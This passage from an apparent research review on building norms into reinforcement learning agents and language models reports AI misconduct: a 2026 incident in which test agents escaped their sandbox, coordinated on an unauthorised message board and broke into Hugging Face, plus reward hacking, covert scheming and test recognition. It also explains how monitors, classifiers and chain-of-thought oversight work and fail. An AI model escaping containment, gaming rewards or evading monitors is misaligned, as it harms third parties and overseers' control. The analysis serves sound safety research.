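This is a case of norm avoidance. The thesis's formal definition covers an agent that acts against a norm under an exception, if the agent created the exception without good reason or could have reached its goal while complying. It doesn't cover an agent that avoids triggering a duty. Suppose the courier must help any injured person it sees, and it learns to take back streets where it sees nobody. No exception arises and the courier breaks no norm, so the definition doesn't apply, though many people would object to this too.

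Creating an exception can also be innocent. Alcaraz compares people who adopted a dog to get round a COVID-19 lockdown with people who wanted a dog anyway. Under the proposed test, an artificial agent is responsible for an exception, whatever its motive, if another available action would have made the exception less likely. The agent learns extra Q functions for exceptions, compliance and goals. It minimises violations first, then breaches under exceptions for which it is responsible, and considers reward last.

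The most elaborate version behaved as intended in all six test cases, while an agent that only maximised reward did so in one. The cases were tiny worlds without chance events, and Alcaraz decided what the right behaviour was in each. They illustrate the method but provide little evidence about larger environments.

### What people understand from explanations

In two studies, people answered questions about explanations of norm-related decisions. Both studies used planners that follow written rules, so they don't show whether people can understand a trained policy.

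*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a shopping robot whose owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one of them, and its rule against stealing outranks its rule to bring home everything the owner wants. If someone asks why it didn't take both, the robot can describe that alternative, name the rule it would have broken, and state that breaking this rule is worse than breaking the other.

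Kasenberg and colleagues recruited 90 people online and had usable data from 89. Each person read and rated five dialogues. Some people read full explanations, while others read vague ones, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules, or ones that contained barely translated logical formulas. The full explanations scored significantly higher than both others for clarity and for how well people felt they understood the robot's decisions. People who read the full explanations also trusted the robot more than those who read the formulas, but not significantly more than those who read the vague explanations (p = 0.06). Kasenberg and colleagues nevertheless count their hypothesis about trust as confirmed. All these measures are self-reported, and someone can feel that they understand a robot and still predict its behaviour wrongly.

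Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, tested how people predict a robot's ethical verdicts. They recruited 300 people and analysed responses from 245, after excluding those who finished in under 3 minutes or took over 30. The published sizes of the six groups add up to 242. Participants read a robot's verdict on whether a man may pull a lever to divert a trolley from five people to one. The explanation was based on one of three principles: avoid inherently bad actions, save the most lives, or do not cause harm. Participants then rated how likely the robot was to reach various verdicts on pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley.

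People who read the explanation about saving lives thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing than the other groups did. The robot that saves lives and the robot that avoids bad actions had both approved of pulling the lever, so the difference between those two groups must come from the explanations, not the verdicts. Adding a sentence about the alternative action made no significant difference. The study had no group without an explanation and covered only one pair of dilemmas. It compared average ratings, so it doesn't show how many people predicted correctly.

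*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested whether explanations help people identify the cause of an agent's failure, randomly assigning 37 people to receive explanations and 33 to receive none. This design is useful for further work, although the study concerns failures and not norms.

Most claims that an ethical learning agent is interpretable seem to be based on its design, not on measurements of what people understand. A planner's stated rule determines its plan, but a trained agent's policy may not match its explanation, so people could understand the explanation perfectly and still be wrong about the policy. Researchers could test for this by explaining the courier agent's norms to one group of people and not to another, asking both groups which routes it will take in a new town, and comparing their answers with the routes it takes.

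## Evidence from deployed language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, are among the most widely used agents trained by reinforcement learning. A model writes text one short piece, or token, at a time. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete. Many models can also run programs or send requests over a network, so their output can affect things outside the conversation.

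Developers put ethical requirements in several parts of these systems at once:

| Component | Placement | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model that scores answers | Reward term | Training |
| Separate model that scores harm, with a limit on the average | Cost constraint | Training |
| Written policy that the model learns to reason about | The trained policy itself | Training and use |
| Classifier that checks requests, answers or commands | Post-hoc policy filter | Use |
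| Sandbox, a closed computing environment | Closest to an action mask | Mainly training and testing |

### From one score to two

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. If the raters weigh helpfulness against harm in a single judgement, avoiding harm becomes a term in the reward with a weight that nobody has explicitly stated.

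Dai and colleagues separated the two judgements in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Their method solves

maximise E[r] − β·D(π, π_ref) subject to E[c] ≤ d

where r is a reward model's score for helpfulness, c is a cost model's score for harm, and d is the limit. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, and β sets how strongly the method discourages the policy from moving away from it. The over-optimisation experiments suggest that this restraint is wise.

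*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how the cost model learns. The training data record which of two answers is safer and whether each one is safe or unsafe. The model learns from the comparisons to give the less safe answer a higher score, and from the labels to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. Without the labels, the scores would rank answers but have no zero point, so a fixed limit would not separate safe answers from unsafe ones.

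Unlike in a count of trespasses, negative scores can offset positive ones. If nine answers score −1 and a tenth scores 9, the average is 0, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though one answer in ten is seriously harmful.

The algorithm enforces the limit with a Lagrangian multiplier, which it adjusts using a moving average of recent costs. It stops adjusting the multiplier when training ends, so the average cost can exceed the limit if users then ask more dangerous questions.

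Later methods change the constraint or apply it at a different stage. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which is directly relevant to the problem of one very harmful answer among nine safe ones. The paper's own method, LARA, is a post-hoc filter that leaves the trained model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates text.

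### Rewards that state a moral rule

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, object that the values in human preference data are opaque and implicit. They wrote explicit moral rewards instead and used them to fine-tune a language model, meaning that they trained an existing model further. The training game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each round earns the following points, with the model's first:

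| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Model defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns the model 1 point more than cooperating in the current round, whatever its partner does. A utilitarian reward depends on results, for example the sum of both players' points. Cooperating raises that sum by 2 whatever the partner does, so the model no longer gains by defecting. A deontological reward depends on the act itself and could, for example, penalise defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. A penalty of more than 1 point outweighs the gain from defecting in that round.

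In some runs the model played with a fixed tit-for-tat program, which copied the model's last move, and in others with a second language model that was learning at the same time. Tennant and colleagues report that moral fine-tuning can make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had developed, and that some moral strategies carried over to several other matrix games, which, like this one, are defined by a small table of payoffs.

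Transfer between matrix games is a modest test of how a model handles unfamiliar situations, since the new games still offer a few labelled moves with known payoffs. Violations are also easy to detect in these games, because the program running the game has access to every move. A detector has much less information when a model advises a patient or edits a company's files.

The two example rewards also differ in how well they protect the model from exploitation. Against a partner who always defects, the two players get a combined 4 points if the model cooperates and 2 if it defects. The utilitarian reward therefore favors cooperating, even though the model gets 0 points and its partner gets all 4. The deontological rule allows the model to retaliate. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could also leave models more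 open to exploitation by self-interested agents.

*MoralReason* (2025) tested a similar idea on written dilemmas. It trained models for 150 steps to favour one moral theory, then measured how often they agreed with it on dilemmas outside the training distribution. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657, but virtue ethics remained difficult. After deontological training, the model's scores for the three theories add up to 1, apart from rounding, so they seem to measure which theory the model favours rather than how well it behaves. The paper also describes that model's utilitarian score of 0.265 as a drop, although its other figures imply that the score started at 0.207.

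### Written policies and checks during use

OpenAI trains its reasoning models to use written safety policies, a method it calls deliberative alignment. According to the 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, the models can reason about these policies when they respond to a potentially unsafe prompt. People can read the policies more easily than a reward model's weights, but the model can still violate them, because the training changes which actions it tends to take without making any action unavailable.

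*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI, working with the evaluator Apollo Research, trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a general specification against scheming before they acted. The rate of covert actions, which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

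Rare but serious failures remained. OpenAI also warns that the models may have become better at recognising tests, which would lower the measured rate without an equal improvement in ordinary use. Evaluators faced the same difficulty with the courier that avoided mud.

Other safeguards act only during use. For standard customers, OpenAI runs classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests before they reach the model. Its coding product, Codex, has an auto-review mode in which a second model checks commands that need elevated permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. Both safeguards fit the definition of a post-hoc filter, although blocking a request stops the whole task, while blocking a command stops only one step.

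Long tasks give a model more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task, so it placed its requirements in both the model and the monitor.

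OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company's reliance on different safeguards changes over a model's life. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's behaviour, it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, the company relies increasingly on what the model has learned and on controls in the surrounding system.

### The Hugging Face incident

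In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents in these tests escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account in August as *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

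The report traces some of the behaviour to rewards in earlier training. One agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and earned a positive reward, which reinforced the shortcut. Another had to set the time on a social media post through an interface that didn't allow this, so it took control of the machine to change the time. In both cases, the reward depended on a correct result and did not penalise how the agent achieved it.

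OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure also increased. OpenAI says the boundary between cheating and acceptable behavior is hard to draw, because developers often want an agent to find an efficient shortcut.

The test, ExploitGym, gave the agents a further reason to break the rules. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An agent with an impossible task resembles the courier that can deliver medicine only by trespassing, because no policy could both pass the task and follow the rules. OpenAI says that its models rarely gave up.

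METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety research group Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had been instructed to use only the intended vulnerability, and they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

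OpenAI says that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Hiding the answers better would address the motive that OpenAI describes, but an agent trying to influence its score would still have a reason to investigate the scorer.

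Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. For much of the analysis they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models under investigation. They warn that it made errors and may have described the agents too charitably.

### What one incident shows about placement

A single escape shows that this sandbox could not contain these agents. The sandbox blocked direct internet access, but unknown flaws in a shared service inside it opened another route. A shield with an incomplete model fails in the same way. *Managing frontier AI risk* concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models.

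The incident also shows that a model can act against a norm stated in its instructions, but we can't tell from it how often this happens or whether different training would have prevented it. The rise in cheating is consistent with rewards having taught the agents to cheat, but OpenAI had no comparison model trained on the same tasks without reward for the shortcuts. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

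OpenAI had also switched off its production classifiers to measure what the models could do. It says the classifiers would have flagged the agents' high-risk output as unsafe. But the assigned task was to exploit software, so a classifier that flags such output may not be able to distinguish the permitted exploit from the attack on Hugging Face.

A later experiment comes closer to comparing placements. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) used in its products. The tendency to compromise infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its level under the simpler research prompts, so changes at run time can have a very large effect without new training. The results are preliminary, and because OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

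Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each case OpenAI tested. That may not be enough when hundreds of agents are at work. If 700 agents each tried one dangerous command and a reviewer caught 99% of them, about seven commands would still get through.

Outside evaluators may provide more evidence. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators access to its models and systems, and that METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes one of the claims Apollo will assess, which is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers'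 intentions.

California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro quotes the state's attorney general as calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Eighty incidents would be better evidence of a pattern than one, but estimating a rate would also require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Comparing placements would require knowing which safeguards were active in each run.

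### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI monitors this reasoning but tries to keep it from the automated graders, the language models whose scores help determine the reward. If the reward depended on the reasoning, a model could learn to write reasoning that earns approval, making it less useful for oversight.

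Designers choose where to place a violation detector. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and stops a run acts as a filter. If its verdict also changed the reward, it would become a reward term, and the agent would learn to satisfy it. Keeping the verdict out of the reward gives evaluators an independent check for reward hacking.

As a result, the reward can't distinguish two agents that take the same actions for different reasons, like the two couriers at the gate. The monitor may still influence training indirectly. OpenAI plans to intervene in training runs when misaligned behaviour passes set thresholds, and if engineers keep revising a run until the monitor raises fewer alarms, they are selecting for a model that the monitor doesn't flag. This pressure is much weaker than a reward for every episode.

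Developers have not always kept chains of thought out of the reward. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that some graders saw chains of thought during the training of recent models. The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which offers evidence that the exposure did not damage monitoring. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function for Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time, so a developer's stated policy is weak evidence of what entered the reward.
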